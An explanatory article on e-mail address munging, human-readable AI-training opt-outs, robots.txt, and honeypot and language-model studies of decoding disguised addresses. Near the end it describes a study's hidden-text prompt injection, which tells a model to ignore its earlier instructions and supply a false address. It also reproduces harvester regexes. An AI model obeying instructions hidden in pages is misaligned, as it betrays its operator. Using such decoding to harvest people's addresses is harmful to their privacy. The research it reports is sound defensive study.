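# Human-Readable Opt-Outs from AI Training and the History of E-mail Address Munging

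## Hiding text from a machine and asking a machine to stay away

Address munging is disguising an e-mail address so that a person can reconstruct it but a simple program cannot. Spammers run programs that collect addresses from public pages, so people who post on web pages and in Usenet newsgroups, an older system of public discussion boards, have long written "name at example dot com" instead of the working address. AI developers now gather web pages in bulk to train their models, and many people who publish online want to keep their content out of those collections. Some use an opt-out marker, which is any sign on or near the content by which its owner refuses AI training. A human-readable marker is one written for people, such as a sentence, a badge or a clause in the terms of use. A machine-readable marker has a form that software can detect and act on, though lawyers dispute what qualifies.

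Munging and human-readable markers look alike because in both, someone writes for people and expects a program to get a different result. This similarity leads some to hope that a notice people can read and machines cannot will keep content out of AI training, much as munging was meant to keep addresses off spam lists. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what the collecting programs do with the pages they collect.

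### How a harvester finds an address

A harvester is a program that collects e-mail addresses from web pages. It requests a page from a web server, as a browser does, and receives its source, which is the page's text mixed with the HTML code that controls its layout. The harvester searches the source for anything that looks like an address, adds each match to a list, and follows links to other pages. Its operator usually sends spam to the addresses or sells the list to spammers.

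The search uses a regular expression, which is a formula for the shape of a piece of text. A simple one for addresses looks like this:

```
[a-z0-9._-]+@[a-z0-9.-]+\.[a-z]{2,}
```

The harvester looks for a run of letters, digits, dots, underscores or hyphens, then an @ sign, then a similar run, then a dot and at least two letters. Suppose a potter named Ada publishes an essay about glazes on her website and gives her address as ada@example.com. The address fits this pattern, so the harvester stores it. If she writes "ada at example dot com" instead, the harvester skips it because the line contains no @ sign.

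This works only until the operator changes the formula. A second pattern, for words with "at" and "dot" between them, would recover Ada's address. It would also produce some useless addresses, which a spammer can tolerate. For example, it would turn "Look at example dot com for prices" into look@example.com, which probably belongs to nobody.

People have disguised e-mail addresses in various ways. Some reverse the address, space out its letters, or insert a word such as REMOVEME for the correspondent to delete. Others change only the page's source, using character codes for the @ sign or a short script that assembles the address in the browser. Visitors still see a normal address, but a program that searches the source without decoding it won't find one. Some people post a picture of the address instead, so its letters don't appear in the text. Most of these methods make extra work for honest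 correspondents, and pictures and scripts can shut out people who rely on screen readers.

### How a training crawler collects a page

A training crawler is a program that downloads web pages for training AI models. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot. Many training datasets start instead from the archive of the non-profit Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, crawls roughly three billion pages in each cycle.

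The crawler takes a web address from a queue, requests the page under its own name and receives the same kind of source that a harvester does. Common Crawl keeps this raw response in a WARC file, an archive format for web data. Text extraction then strips out menus, footers and code and keeps the main text. Common Crawl publishes a plain-text version of its pages in separate files, which are about a sixth the size of the raw ones, according to Skeptric's technical blog post *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl*. Some developers instead run their own, stricter extraction on the raw files. They then filter out duplicates, spam and pages in languages they do not need, and store the rest as a training set.

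Nobody looks at the pages as they are processed. At one second per page, a person would need about 95 years to look through one Common Crawl cycle. A sentence that forbids AI training therefore has an effect only if someone has written software to find it and the sentence is still in the text when that software runs. If Ada puts her refusal in the footer, strict extraction may delete it along with the menu and the copyright line but keep the whole essay.

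### What robots.txt does

Site owners can also state a refusal before any page changes hands. They do it in robots.txt, a text file on the website that lists, for named crawlers, the pages its owner asks them not to fetch. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022. Four lines are enough for an example:

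```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each "User-agent" line opens a group of rules. A crawler that follows the standard downloads the file and applies the rules in the group with its own name, or the rules in the asterisk group if it has no group of its own. A lone slash covers every page on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing, while every other crawler should skip only the drafts folder. CCBot is one of those other crawlers, so Ada's essay can still enter Common Crawl's archive, and any developer who uses the archive can get it there.

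A crawler may fetch any page that no robots.txt rule covers, or the whole site if it has no robots.txt. Even an explicit rule has little force. *RFC 9309*, the formal version of the standard, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that crawlers are "requested to honor" them. It also uses the word MUST for what a crawler does with the rules, but only as a condition for conforming to the standard, and a web server will still send the page to a crawler that never opened the file. Controlling access requires a proper security measure, such as a login. Koster and colleagues also warn that listing a path in robots.txt makes it public, so the file can't be used to hide a page.

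OpenAI similarly writes in its documentation that disallowing GPTBot "indicates" that a site's content should not go into training. It adds that robots.txt rules may not apply when its software fetches a page because a ChatGPT user asked a question.

The file can also hold comments for human readers, since crawler software skips anything after a # sign. Ada could write "# Please do not train AI on my essays" at the top of her robots.txt. Well-behaved crawlers always open that file, but her comment would not affect them. Leaving out the # sign would not help, because Google's software drops lines it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A machine-readable marker has to use a vocabulary that the collector has already agreed to look for. An IETF working group makes it a premise of its draft on the subject that those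 who might use the content need preferences in a form that an automated system can easily process.

Such a vocabulary for AI training is only now emerging. An Anthropic engineer proposed a shared signal in October 2026, after what Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, calls years of disputes between publishers and companies that crawl the web. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the syntax of robots.txt, but the site owner writes a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, on the "User-agent" line instead of a crawler's name. "Disallow" then means that the owner does not want those pages used to train generative AI. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support the signal. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, none had implemented it by early November, and the firmest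 date is Microsoft's, 1 February 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary.

The new signal does not keep crawlers away. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes Microsoft as saying, "These settings govern use of content, not crawl access." A crawler can download Ada's essay, and her refusal takes effect later, when the developer decides what to leave out of the training set. By then the developer has a copy, and Ada has to trust a decision she cannot observe.

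### One page in four versions

Suppose Ada publishes her essay, with her address below it, in four versions. In the robots.txt version, her file disallows every crawler. In the picture version, she saves the words "No AI training" as an image, with no text description in the source. Both versions show her address in plain text.

| Version of the page | What a harvester's operator ends up with | What a training crawler's operator ends up with |
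|---|---|---|
| Plain address | The address | The essay and the address |
| Munged address | Nothing, if the program searches only for the usual pattern | The essay and the words "ada at example dot com" |
| Refusal in robots.txt | The address, unless the operator honours robots.txt | Nothing from this visit if the operator honours robots.txt; otherwise the essay and the address |
| Refusal only as a picture | The address | The essay and the address, without the refusal |

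Neither the munged address nor the picture contains the string of characters that a simple program searches for. The program therefore missed Ada's address, which stayed off the list even though the operator would have taken it if he could. Hiding her refusal in the same way does not protect her essay, because the essay is still there in ordinary letters and the program misses only her objection to its being copied.

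A disguise protects text when a machine fails to read it, whereas a refusal works only if the machine reads it and its operator obeys. The software may never detect the refusal, or it may detect it and the operator may ignore it. It is hard for Ada to tell which has happened. Finding out how often operators ignore refusals requires tests of crawler compliance.

Better software therefore makes hiding text from a machine less effective, but it can make a request to stay away more effective. A program that can read text in pictures can read an e-mail address posted as an image. It also gives Ada's picture of a refusal its first chance of working, provided that someone at the developer chooses to run it for that purpose and to drop the pages where it finds a "no". A site owner can attach a refusal to an image more directly by writing it into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with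 the picture. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, covers such formats.

The table also shows why munging does not carry over easily from addresses to essays. A harvester has to recognise an address to collect it, and munging makes the address harder to recognise. A training crawler takes the whole text without looking for anything in particular, so "ada at example dot com" goes into the dataset along with the rest. To protect her essay the way munging protects an address, Ada would have to disguise the essay itself, and her readers would then have to decode it.

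A workshop report on AI and web content, published by the RFC Editor, separates declarative mechanisms from active ones. Terms of service, embedded metadata and robots.txt are declarative because they state a preference. Paywalls and blocks on particular crawlers are active. Munging is closer to the active group because it doesn't need the harvester's cooperation. A human-readable marker is declarative, even if it looks like munging on the page.

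### What it means for a marker to hold up

Whether an opt-out marker works can mean whether it stops the content from being collected, whether the refusal is legally valid, or whether the content's owner could later prove a breach. A marker can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

The robots.txt refusal prevents collection of the essay only by crawlers that obey it. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for site owners, calls compliance "honour-based" and adds that a refusal does not remove content already in a training set.

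The legal validity of an opt-out concerns what the collector was entitled to do, whether or not anything stopped him. A sentence that every crawler ignored may still have made the copying unlawful. That may depend on its form, because EU copyright law refers to machine-readable means for refusals on the web, and a German lawsuit has depended partly on whether a sentence in plain English qualifies. Some of the text that people add to robots.txt is meant to have legal effect. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, wrote a policy text for its customers' robots.txt files. Its last paragraph, which no crawler needs but a judge might, reminds anyone who automates access that the signals may carry legal rights.

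Ada would find it hard to prove that a developer trained a model on her essay despite her refusal. Her server keeps a log of visitors, but a crawler's operator chooses the name that appears there. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that GPTBot uses, so she can check whether a visitor with that name came from OpenAI, but she has no such list for a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Even a reliable log entry shows only that somebody fetched the page, not whether the essay passed the filters and went into a model. A developer who took the essay from Common Crawl would not appear in her log at all. She would also need to show that the marker was in place when the page was copied. Common Crawl's raw archive may help her with this, because Common Crawl does not alter its WARC files after writing them, so a footer sentence that text extraction removed is still in the original response.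 If the refusal was only a picture, the archived page may contain only the name of the image file.

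## Honeypot tests of disguised e-mail addresses, 2002 to 2012

Researchers can find out fairly easily whether a harvester has taken an e-mail address, whereas Ada would struggle to prove that a developer trained a model on her essay. They create a new address, publish it in one place and wait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to it, so any message suggests that somebody collected it there. Researchers call such an address a honeypot. From 2002 onwards, several researchers published plain and disguised addresses side by side and compared the spam that arrived.

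### Five disguises and how to undo them

Ada's address could take any of these forms in the source of her page:

| Disguise | Page source | What a harvester must add |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the symbols | `ada at example dot com` | A second search pattern |
| HTML character codes | `&#97;&#100;&#97;&#64;example&#46;com` | A decoding step before the search |
| Text reversed through CSS, the web's styling language | `<span style="unicode-bidi:bidi-override; direction:rtl">moc.elpmaxe@ada</span>` | A search of the reversed text, or software that applies the page's styles |
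| Assembly by JavaScript | `<script>document.write("ada"+"@"+"example"+".com")</script>` | Software that runs scripts |
| Image | `<img src="contact.png">` | Image downloads and text recognition |

The second pattern for "at" and "dot" fits on one line:

```
([a-z0-9._-]+)[\s\[(]+at[\s\])]+([a-z0-9-]+)[\s\[(]+dot[\s\])]+([a-z]{2,})
```

The harvester ignores capitalization in this search. It captures the name, the domain and the ending, and joins them with an @ sign and a dot. The same line recovers "ada [at] example [dot] com" and "ada(at)example(dot)com". It misses a variant that Ullman (2009) gives, "myname [AT] example -DOT- com", until the operator adds a hyphen to the characters allowed around the two words. Matching an address with a longer domain requires another small change to let the "dot" part repeat.

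HTML character codes are even easier to undo. Browsers decode them whenever they display a page, and most programming languages have a ready-made function that does the same. In Python, a harvester can run `html.unescape(page)` and then search with its original pattern. Decoding produces no false matches, unlike the pattern for "at" and "dot".

The reversed version uses a style instruction to make the browser display the letters from right to left. Visitors see the normal address, but in the source nothing after the @ sign looks like a domain, so the usual pattern skips it unless the name contains a dot. For example, ada.smith@example.com becomes "moc.elpmaxe@htims.ada" in the source, which fits the pattern, and the harvester would store a useless address. An operator who knew of the trick could look for endings spelled backwards, such as "moc." at the start of a match.

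To undo scripts in general, a harvester needs software that can run them. The script in the table is simple enough that a harvester could instead find the address by deleting the quotation marks and plus signs. ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, prevents this. The page source then contains nqn@rknzcyr.pbz, and a script in the visitor's browser turns it back into Ada's address. A harvester may store the coded string because it looks like an address, but mail sent to it will not reach her.

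Project Honey Pot, a network of decoy web pages for tracking harvesters, recommended scripts and images as the strongest disguises. Its undated advice page, *How to Avoid Being Harvested by Spambots*, rates both as 100% successful at the time of writing. Project Honey Pot argued that a harvester that ran every script would risk endless loops and crashes. One that read images would have to download and process every picture on the pages it visited, which Project Honey Pot thought was probably beyond even Google's computing power. Reading text in images has since come to require far fewer computing resources.

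### The first tests

*Why Am I Getting All This Spam?* (2003) describes an early and still-cited test by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. In the summer of 2002, the group created more than 250 addresses from random letters and digits. It used each one in a single place and collected mail for six months. Of the 8,842 spam messages it counted, 8,609 went to addresses on public web pages. On the same three websites, the group had also posted addresses written with "at" and "dot" and addresses in HTML character codes, and these received no spam. It concluded that harvesters were "not presently capable" of collecting disguised addresses, but warned that this might change.

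According to IT World Canada's *Study answers*, six plain addresses received all 8,609 messages. The one that stayed online for six months at GetNetWise, an internet-safety site with links from AOL and Yahoo, received 6,035. Its counterpart at ConsumerPrivacyGuide, a newer site, received 200. Much of the total therefore reflects the popularity of one website. All six plain addresses received spam and none of the disguised addresses on those sites did, which is better evidence for disguising addresses than the total is.

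The group also took some plain addresses offline after two weeks. Those addresses then received two or three messages on a typical day, while addresses still online received thirty or more. Spammers seem to have preferred recently collected lists.

The Usenet result is much weaker. The group posted messages to 13 newsgroups with a plain address in the header and both plain and disguised addresses in the text. Of the 110 spam messages that came through Usenet, fewer than 1% went to an address in the text, and none went to a disguised one. Harvesters apparently took addresses mainly from the headers, so this part of the test could not show whether the disguises made any difference.

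In 2005 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a similar test. They created 150 e-mail accounts and posted the addresses on 50 internet sites, including message boards, blogs, chat rooms and newsgroups. Over five weeks, the undisguised addresses received more than 6,400 spam messages and the disguised ones received one. The agency called disguising addresses "very effective" and recommended it to consumers.

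However, ASIS International's *Web sites provide rich harvest for spammers* (2006) reports that the FTC disguised only four addresses. That is too few for a firm conclusion, because harvesters also miss many plain addresses. In *The Impact that Placing Email Addresses on the Internet has...*, Schryen (2007) found that a little over 43% of the plain addresses his honeypot placed on the web received spam, compared with about 27% of those in newsgroups and about 4% of those given to newsletters. Schryen intended the design to be extensible to disguised addresses, but these figures show only how exposed an address is in each kind of place.

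Other tests found rates for published addresses that ranged from very low to very high. *More on E-mail Harvesting* (Turner, 2005) summarises an earlier FTC study in which investigators placed 250 new addresses in 175 locations, and 86% of those on web pages received spam within six weeks. *Network-level characteristics of spamming* (Kokkodis, Faloutsos and Markopoulou, 2011) reports that 34% of publicised honeypot accounts received spam. In *Spampot test results* (2008), Keays describes putting several versions of an address on his own site and giving up on the comparison after the plain one had received two messages in several months.

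The choice of base rate changes what the FTC's four addresses can show. Suppose that the disguise did nothing, that each address had Schryen's 43% chance of drawing spam, and that the four chances were independent. The probability that no more than one address drew spam would then be

```
0.57^4 + 4 × 0.43 × 0.57^3 ≈ 0.42
```

The FTC would have had about a 40% chance of seeing a result at least this good. At the 86% rate from its earlier study, the chance falls to about 1%. The volume of mail is somewhat stronger evidence for the disguise than this calculation, because the undisguised addresses received more than 40 messages each on average and the one disguised address that drew spam received only one.

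### Comparing one disguise with another

The computer scientist Xavier Leroy tested ten ways of writing an address on a single web page, which he put online in December 2004 and monitored for 21 months. *Harvesting experiment (2)* (Leroy, 2004) reports that spam reached the plain addresses after three days. It reached addresses in clickable links written in HTML character codes after twelve days, which suggests that at least one harvester was already decoding them. An address in the same codes but without a link received only one message. An address written with "AT" and "DOT" in ordinary text received none, and neither did one assembled by a script.

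Leroy also posted a link that combined "AT" and "DOT" with URL encoding, in which `%40` stands for the @ sign. That address received one message, a scam letter in May 2005 that also reached the unlinked address in HTML codes. The sender may have used software that decoded both addresses, or may have copied them by hand, which munging cannot prevent.

Two of Leroy's addresses contained a plus sign, as in sitcurn1+tag, and were otherwise plain. Leroy received no spam at the linked address, but a lot arrived for a non-existent address that began with "tag". Harvesters apparently used patterns that did not allow a plus sign and kept only the part after it, which accidentally protected the working address.

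Silvan Mühlemann ran a longer comparison and published it on a technical blog in July 2008. Perishable Press (2010) describes it as an experiment of a year and a half in which the test accounts received between zero and 1,800 spam messages. The how-to article *Does email address obfuscation actually prevent spam* reproduces his results by volume:

| Form of the address | Spam received |
|---|---|
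| Plain text | 21 MB |
| URL encoding | 7.9 MB |
| Address split by HTML comments | 7.1 MB |
| HTML character codes for "@" and "." | 1.6 MB |
| Assembly by JavaScript | 0.144 MB |
| "at" and "dot" | 0.084 MB |
| ROT13, decoded by JavaScript | 0 MB |
| Reversed text through CSS | 0 MB |
| Extra characters that CSS hides from visitors | 0 MB |

Megabytes are an unreliable measure of how many messages an address received, because one message with a large attachment can outweigh dozens of short ones. If the plain address received the 1,800 messages, their average size was about 12 kilobytes. At that size, the "at" and "dot" address received around seven messages and the JavaScript address around twelve. The difference between those two means little, particularly as the comparison appears to have used one account for each method. The gap between them and the forms at the top of the table is large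 enough to take more seriously.

The forms that drew the most spam were the ones that ordinary web software decodes anyway. Any program that decodes links and strips out HTML comments will recover the second and third addresses in the table, even if its author never thought about munging. But to recover "ada at example dot com", someone has to know that people write addresses this way and add a pattern for it. Addresses spelled out in words, which any reader can decode without a browser, drew about a twentieth as much spam as those written in character codes.

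### Tracing an address to its harvester

Counting spam shows that someone collected an address but not who did it. Project Honey Pot solves this by giving every visitor to its decoy pages a different address. *Revealing social networks of spammers through spectral clustering* (2013), a study of its data, explains that mail to one of these addresses therefore identifies the visitor who took it. People do not see the addresses when they look at a decoy page, so the visitors caught this way are programs. The project now monitors about 530 million trap addresses and has identified 916,290 harvesters, according to Project Honey Pot's *Stop Spammers Before They Even Get Your Address!*

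Project Honey Pot says in its advice on munging that some of the most advanced harvesters can decode every form except scripts and images. It adds that the better techniques still stopped at least 85% of harvesters in recent studies, but predicts that this share will fall as the programs improve.

Because a few harvesters do most of the collecting, the share of harvesters that a disguise stops can differ from the share of spam it prevents. In *The Harvester, the Botmaster, and the Spammer*, Stringhini, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2014) recorded spam from December 2012 to May 2013 to addresses that they had shown to web visitors since 2010. They traced the collection to 75 network addresses, which they grouped into nine harvesters. Four of the network addresses had collected 70% of the e-mail addresses that later received spam. A disguise that stopped the 85% of harvesters that could not decode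 munging would have prevented little spam if the busiest harvesters were among the other 15%, but nearly all of it if that 15% were minor ones.

Resale of harvested addresses also distorts spam counts. Stringhini and colleagues found that several spammers, using different networks of infected computers, sent mail to addresses that one harvester had collected. The researchers took this as a sign that the harvester's operators sold their lists. One program that decodes a disguised address can therefore lead to as much spam as several would, and counting messages does not reveal how many programs decoded it.

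In *Spamology*, Shue, Gupta and colleagues came closest to a fair test of replacing the @ sign with the word "at". From September 2008, they ran a script on two pages of their research group's website. Each time a visitor loaded either page, the script generated two new addresses, one with an @ sign and one with "at" in its place, and put them in a part of the source that browsers do not display. Each harvester therefore received both forms on the same page at the same time, which avoids the unequal exposure that weakens the FTC's comparison.

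Over 147 days the script produced 22,150 addresses. Spam reached 55 of them, all written with an @ sign. If the harvesters could read both forms equally well, about half of the 55 should have been "at" addresses. The evidence is a little weaker than 55 independent cases would be, since one harvester may have taken many of the addresses. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the harvesters that led to spam failed to decode "at". The disguise was also about as weak as munging gets, because the researchers left the dot in place, as in "static2 at iucsnrg.com".

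Harvesters were active in those months, even though few addresses received spam. Shue and colleagues also posted eight plain addresses in comments on popular websites, and four of these received a total of 237 spam messages, the first within a day. The researchers found the success of the "at" disguise surprising and advised people not to rely on it, because such schemes are "trivial to defeat".

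Honeypots can also fail to identify a harvester that takes addresses from a search engine, because their logs show only the search engine's visit. *Longtime behavior of harvesting spam bots* (Hohlfeld, Graf and Ciucu, 2012) reported spam to addresses shown only to visitors that identified themselves as Google's crawler. Stringhini and colleagues later saw the same thing and found that the visits came from Google's network. They inferred that some harvesters use search engines instead of visiting the pages themselves. One harvesting program advertised "Access to the Google cache (VERY fast harvesting)".

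### Whether harvesters adapted

*SPAM* (2011), a review of anti-spam technology and law, describes munging as a weak defence that could "temporarily fool" most harvesters, but to which spammers could adapt without much difficulty. This is a common view, and the review offers it as an intuition.

Some harvesters had adapted years earlier. According to eWeek's *FTC Touts Anti-Spam Technologies*, the FTC mentioned in an endnote to its 2005 report that at least one harvesting program seemed to have turned "at" and "dot" back into symbols. The security blogger Dancho Danchev examined a harvester's configuration file and reported that harvesters were starting to pick up "[at]" and "[dot]", according to an undated LinuxSecurity notice, *Inside an email harvesters configuration file*. These reports establish that decoders existed, but not how common they were.

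The tests show no decline between 2002 and early 2009 in the protection gained by writing "at" and "dot" in an address. The advocacy group's disguised addresses received nothing in its six-month test. The FTC's four received one message in 2005, and Mühlemann's had received 0.4% of the plain address's volume by 2008. In late 2008 and early 2009, the harvesters in the study by Shue and colleagues took plain addresses and left the disguised ones next to them. The tests measured different things on different websites, so their results can't be combined into a reliable trend. However, if harvesters had generally switched to decoding disguised addresses, the last test would almost certainly have shown it.

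HTML character codes protected addresses less well. Addresses encoded this way received no spam in the 2002 test, but in Leroy's test the codes delayed spam to linked addresses by only nine days. In Mühlemann's, encoded addresses received about 8% as much spam as plain ones. In *Email address obfuscation*, Mortensen (2026) still finds that the codes block 95% of spammers.

Munging was therefore easy to break, as is commonly claimed, and some operators broke it, but this did not mean that the rest would follow. Shue and colleagues suggest that spammers could collect enough addresses in the usual format and had no need to parse others. The later findings of Stringhini and colleagues fit this explanation. The harvester that collected the most addresses in their data, 415, identified its software by the name of a common Java tool. Earlier researchers had linked the same name to harvesting. Stringhini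 and colleagues concluded that the software had existed for at least eight years, so its operators had apparently found little reason to replace it.

If that explanation is correct, munging worked mainly because few people did it. The line of code that defeats "at" and "dot" is easy to write, but it would have added few addresses to an already long list. If most people had disguised their addresses in the same way, operators would have gained much more from adding it. The honeypots could not test this, because plain addresses were plentiful throughout the decade.

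Address lists trade slowly, so the tests could also have missed decoders by ending too soon. Stringhini and colleagues measured the time between the collection of an address and the first spam to it. The median was five days for the two quickest harvesters, but 343 and 548 days for the two slowest. The FTC stopped after five weeks, Shue and colleagues after 147 days and the advocacy group after six months. A harvester that decoded a disguised address and sold it a year later would have gone undetected in all three tests. Leroy and Mühlemann waited long enough to catch most such sales, but they tested very few addresses.

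## Disguised addresses in 2026: a live honeypot and language models

The older honeypot tests ended before language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could read a disguised address as easily as a person can. Spencer Mortensen still runs a honeypot on his website. In its latest results, from 8 August 2026, most harvesters still failed on disguises that a programmer could undo in minutes. Researchers have shown, however, that language models can undo nearly all of them.

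### One page with an address for each disguise

Mortensen's honeypot is an article about hiding e-mail addresses in which each technique protects a different working address. Large mail providers silently discard the most obvious spam, so he set up his own mail server and switched off all filtering of mail before it reached the server. The addresses have never been in any database that could have been stolen, and they have received tens of thousands of spam messages.

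Mortensen counts spammers instead of messages, so one prolific sender cannot distort the result. For each spammer, he lists the addresses that have received that spammer's mail and infers that the spammer does not know the others. If a spammer writes to the plain address and the one in HTML character codes, but never to the one with "AT" and "DOT", Mortensen concludes that the harvester behind that spammer's list decoded the character codes but not the words. He counts addresses in visible text and addresses in clickable links separately, because harvesters usually collect one kind or the other.

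| Disguise in visible text | Share of 742 spammers blocked | Spammers who had the address (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 742 |
| HTML character codes | 95% | 37 |
| "AT" and "DOT" | 97% | 22 |
| Address split by an HTML comment | 99% | 7 |
| Written instruction to delete part of the address | 100% | 0 to 3 |
| Image | 100% | 0 to 3 |
| Reversed text through CSS | 100% | 0 to 3 |
| Assembly by JavaScript | 100% | 0 to 3 |

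The last column is calculated from the percentages, assuming that Mortensen rounds to the nearest whole number. For links, he counted 698 spammers. Character codes blocked 99% of them and URL encoding blocked 96%.

URL encoding and HTML comments did much worse in Mühlemann's 2008 comparison. He measured megabytes and Mortensen counts senders, so the figures do not prove that harvesters have become worse at decoding, but they give no sign of improvement. Mortensen seems puzzled, writing that character codes "should be worthless" and yet stop most harvesters.

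The row for the written instruction is the most informative about whether harvesters already use language models. Ada could publish "ada.glaze@example.com (remove the .glaze before writing to me)". A harvester with an ordinary search pattern would store the address as written, and mail to it would not reach her. W3C's *Re* (2005), a post on a mailing list of the web's main standards body, recommended such instructions because spammers would need "fairly advanced text-recognition techniques" to follow them automatically. Language models can now follow them, but at most three of the 742 spammers had the corrected address. If many harvesters used language models to read pages, the number should be far higher.

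Mortensen's percentages are less precise than a count of 742 spammers suggests. Because spammers resell lists, the 37 who had the character-code address could all be customers of a single harvester, and all 742 may depend on far fewer harvesting programs. The difference between 95% and 97% is about 15 spammers, which the sale of one list could explain. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing "AT" and "DOT" over character codes.

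Mortensen also assumes that spammers don't know an address if they haven't written to it. A spammer who bought every address but has so far written to only some of them therefore counts as blocked by the rest. He may also count one spammer with two identities as two spammers, one of whom seems not to know the disguised address. This is probably rare, because if it were common, some of the apparent spammers would know only a disguised address, and practically all of the 742 had the plain one.

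The larger limitation is that all the results come from one page, and the count includes only spammers who obtained at least one address from it. Mortensen notes that harvesters concentrate on popular pages and largely ignore the rest, so the harvesters that visit his article may differ from those that would find Ada's website. He also calls his samples small. This kind of honeypot attracts bulk spam, and a criminal trying to deceive one particular professor has no reason to write to it, however well his software decodes addresses.

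### What language models can decode

In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the disguises one at a time. They had GPT-4 generate 100 fictitious personal web pages, protected the e-mail address on each page in several ways, and asked ten language models to find it. The standard prompt asked for the person's address without mentioning any disguise. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true address exactly. The researchers also ran older tools on the same pages, including a regular expression like the one a simple harvester uses.

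| Protection | GPT-4 | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| "AT" and "DOT" | 98% | 0% |
| Link labelled "Contact me" | 99% | 100% |
| Placeholders for the owner's name | 81% | 0% |
| Image | 96% | 0% |
| Hidden text with a false address | 0% | 99% |
| Hidden text and name placeholders | 0% | 0% |

The disguise that reduced the regular expression's accuracy to zero lowered GPT-4's by two percentage points. For addresses shown as images, Liu and colleagues report 96% for GPT-4 in one comparison and 100% in another, and 71% for Google's Gemini Pro. The most effective traditional disguise was the name placeholder, such as "first name dot last name at gmail.com", because the model has to find the name elsewhere on the page and insert it.

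An operator could have done this without OpenAI's model. Flan-UL2, a much smaller model that anyone can download, recovered 99% of the "AT" and "DOT" addresses. Some other small models did badly, but they also struggled with plain addresses. Vicuna-13B, for example, found 59% of the plain addresses and 44% of the disguised ones.

Invented pages may be tidier than real ones, so Liu and colleagues also collected the pages of 100 professors at four American universities. About a third of the professors had replaced symbols with words, and GPT-4 recovered 97% of their addresses. Only five had used name placeholders, and GPT-4 recovered four of their addresses. These results come from 2023 models, so they underestimate what a harvester's operator could do today.

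Unlike munging, the hidden text in the table works only on a machine that follows instructions in what it reads, against its operator's wishes. Liu and colleagues added a passage in the same colour as the background, so visitors did not see it. It told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, described the other information on the page as fake and supplied a false address. GPT-4 never returned the real address, but the regular expression, which cannot follow instructions, did.

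The trick would probably not work as well now. When the researchers enclosed the page in random strings to mark it as material to be searched, an older Google model's share of correct addresses rose from 0% to 48%. They also point out that an operator could take a screenshot of the page, which would leave out the hidden text. Some screen readers might read that text aloud, which could mislead blind visitors.

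In *Work-in-progress*, a February 2026 workshop paper, Amsalem and Berger tested newer models on real pages. They chose the 100 professors who had published most often at two leading computer security conferences since 2020 and found each one's address by hand. They then asked three models for each address, in one version giving only the professor's name and in the other providing the source code of the professor's homepage. They asked every question five times in separate sessions, which gave 500 answers per model for each version.

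| Model | With the page: correct / wrong / refused | With the name only: correct / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 443 / 46 / 11 | 156 / 9 / 335 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 403 / 96 / 1 | 395 / 82 / 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 376 / 118 / 6 | 46 / 2 / 452 |

These counts come from the paper's tables. Its abstract gives success rates of 74% for Gemini, 60% for ChatGPT and 40% for Claude, which don't match the counts for either version of the question.

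When given the page, all three models gave the right address at least three-quarters of the time, but this doesn't measure how well they decode disguises. Gemini did almost as well without the page, so it must have recalled, looked up or guessed most of the addresses. Many universities build addresses from first and last names, so they are fairly easy to guess. ChatGPT and Claude improved much more with the page, but largely because they stopped refusing to answer. Amsalem and Berger also do not say how many of the 100 addresses were disguised, and they give no success rate for any single disguise.

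They do sort the errors by type. Misread "at" and "dot" forms made up over 40% of Gemini's errors, but only about 10% of ChatGPT's and 7% of Claude's. Gemini's share seems high given that an older Gemini model recovered 96% of such addresses in the study by Liu and colleagues, but the two findings may be compatible. Forty percent of Gemini's 96 wrong answers is about 38. If a third of the professors used the disguise, as in the sample of Liu and colleagues, Gemini would have faced about 170 disguised addresses and read nearly 80% of them correctly. The real figure could be well above or below that, because the number of disguised addresses is unknown.

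### How much of this needs a language model

The newest measurement suggests that ordinary software can decode most disguised addresses. For *Beyond "[at]"* (2026), Huang, Li and Liu collected the homepages of computer scientists in September 2026 and found addresses for 17,712 of them. Only 53.8% had published the address in plain form. They classified the remaining addresses by how they were presented and estimated how many a collector could recover with each additional capability.

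A search for the usual address pattern would find the addresses of 52.1% of these scholars, missing a few plain addresses that appear only in images. Adding rules for "at", "dot" and similar substitutions would raise the share to 75.3%. Software that also decodes the page's source and runs its scripts would reach 93.8%, and recognizing text in images would bring the total to 95.9%. For the remaining 4.1%, the collector must understand a description or an instruction, such as "my last name at example.edu". In this group, a few scholars wrote their address as a mathematical formula or a computer command, and others replaced the @ sign with a word for it from their own language, such as the Dutch *apestaartje*, "little monkey's tail".

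A language model is therefore needed for only about one address in 25, although it can save an operator from writing rules for the others. It is also slower. Huang and colleagues used rules first and sent a page to language models only when the rules failed. The rules ran about 20 times faster, although the models handled the harder pages. The percentages are estimates based on how each address appears on the page, and the researchers did not run any real harvesters.

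Some disguises also fail without any decoding. Of the scholars whose main address was not in plain form, 6.2% had published the same address in plain text on another page or in a PDF. If Ada munges the address on her contact page but leaves it in plain text in her old CV, a harvester can copy it from the CV.

### Easy to break and mostly unbroken

Liu and colleagues, Amsalem and Berger, and Huang and colleagues all studied what software can do when someone runs it on a page, while Mortensen studied what spammers have actually done. A disguise can therefore be easy to break and still protect an address from nearly everyone who might collect it.

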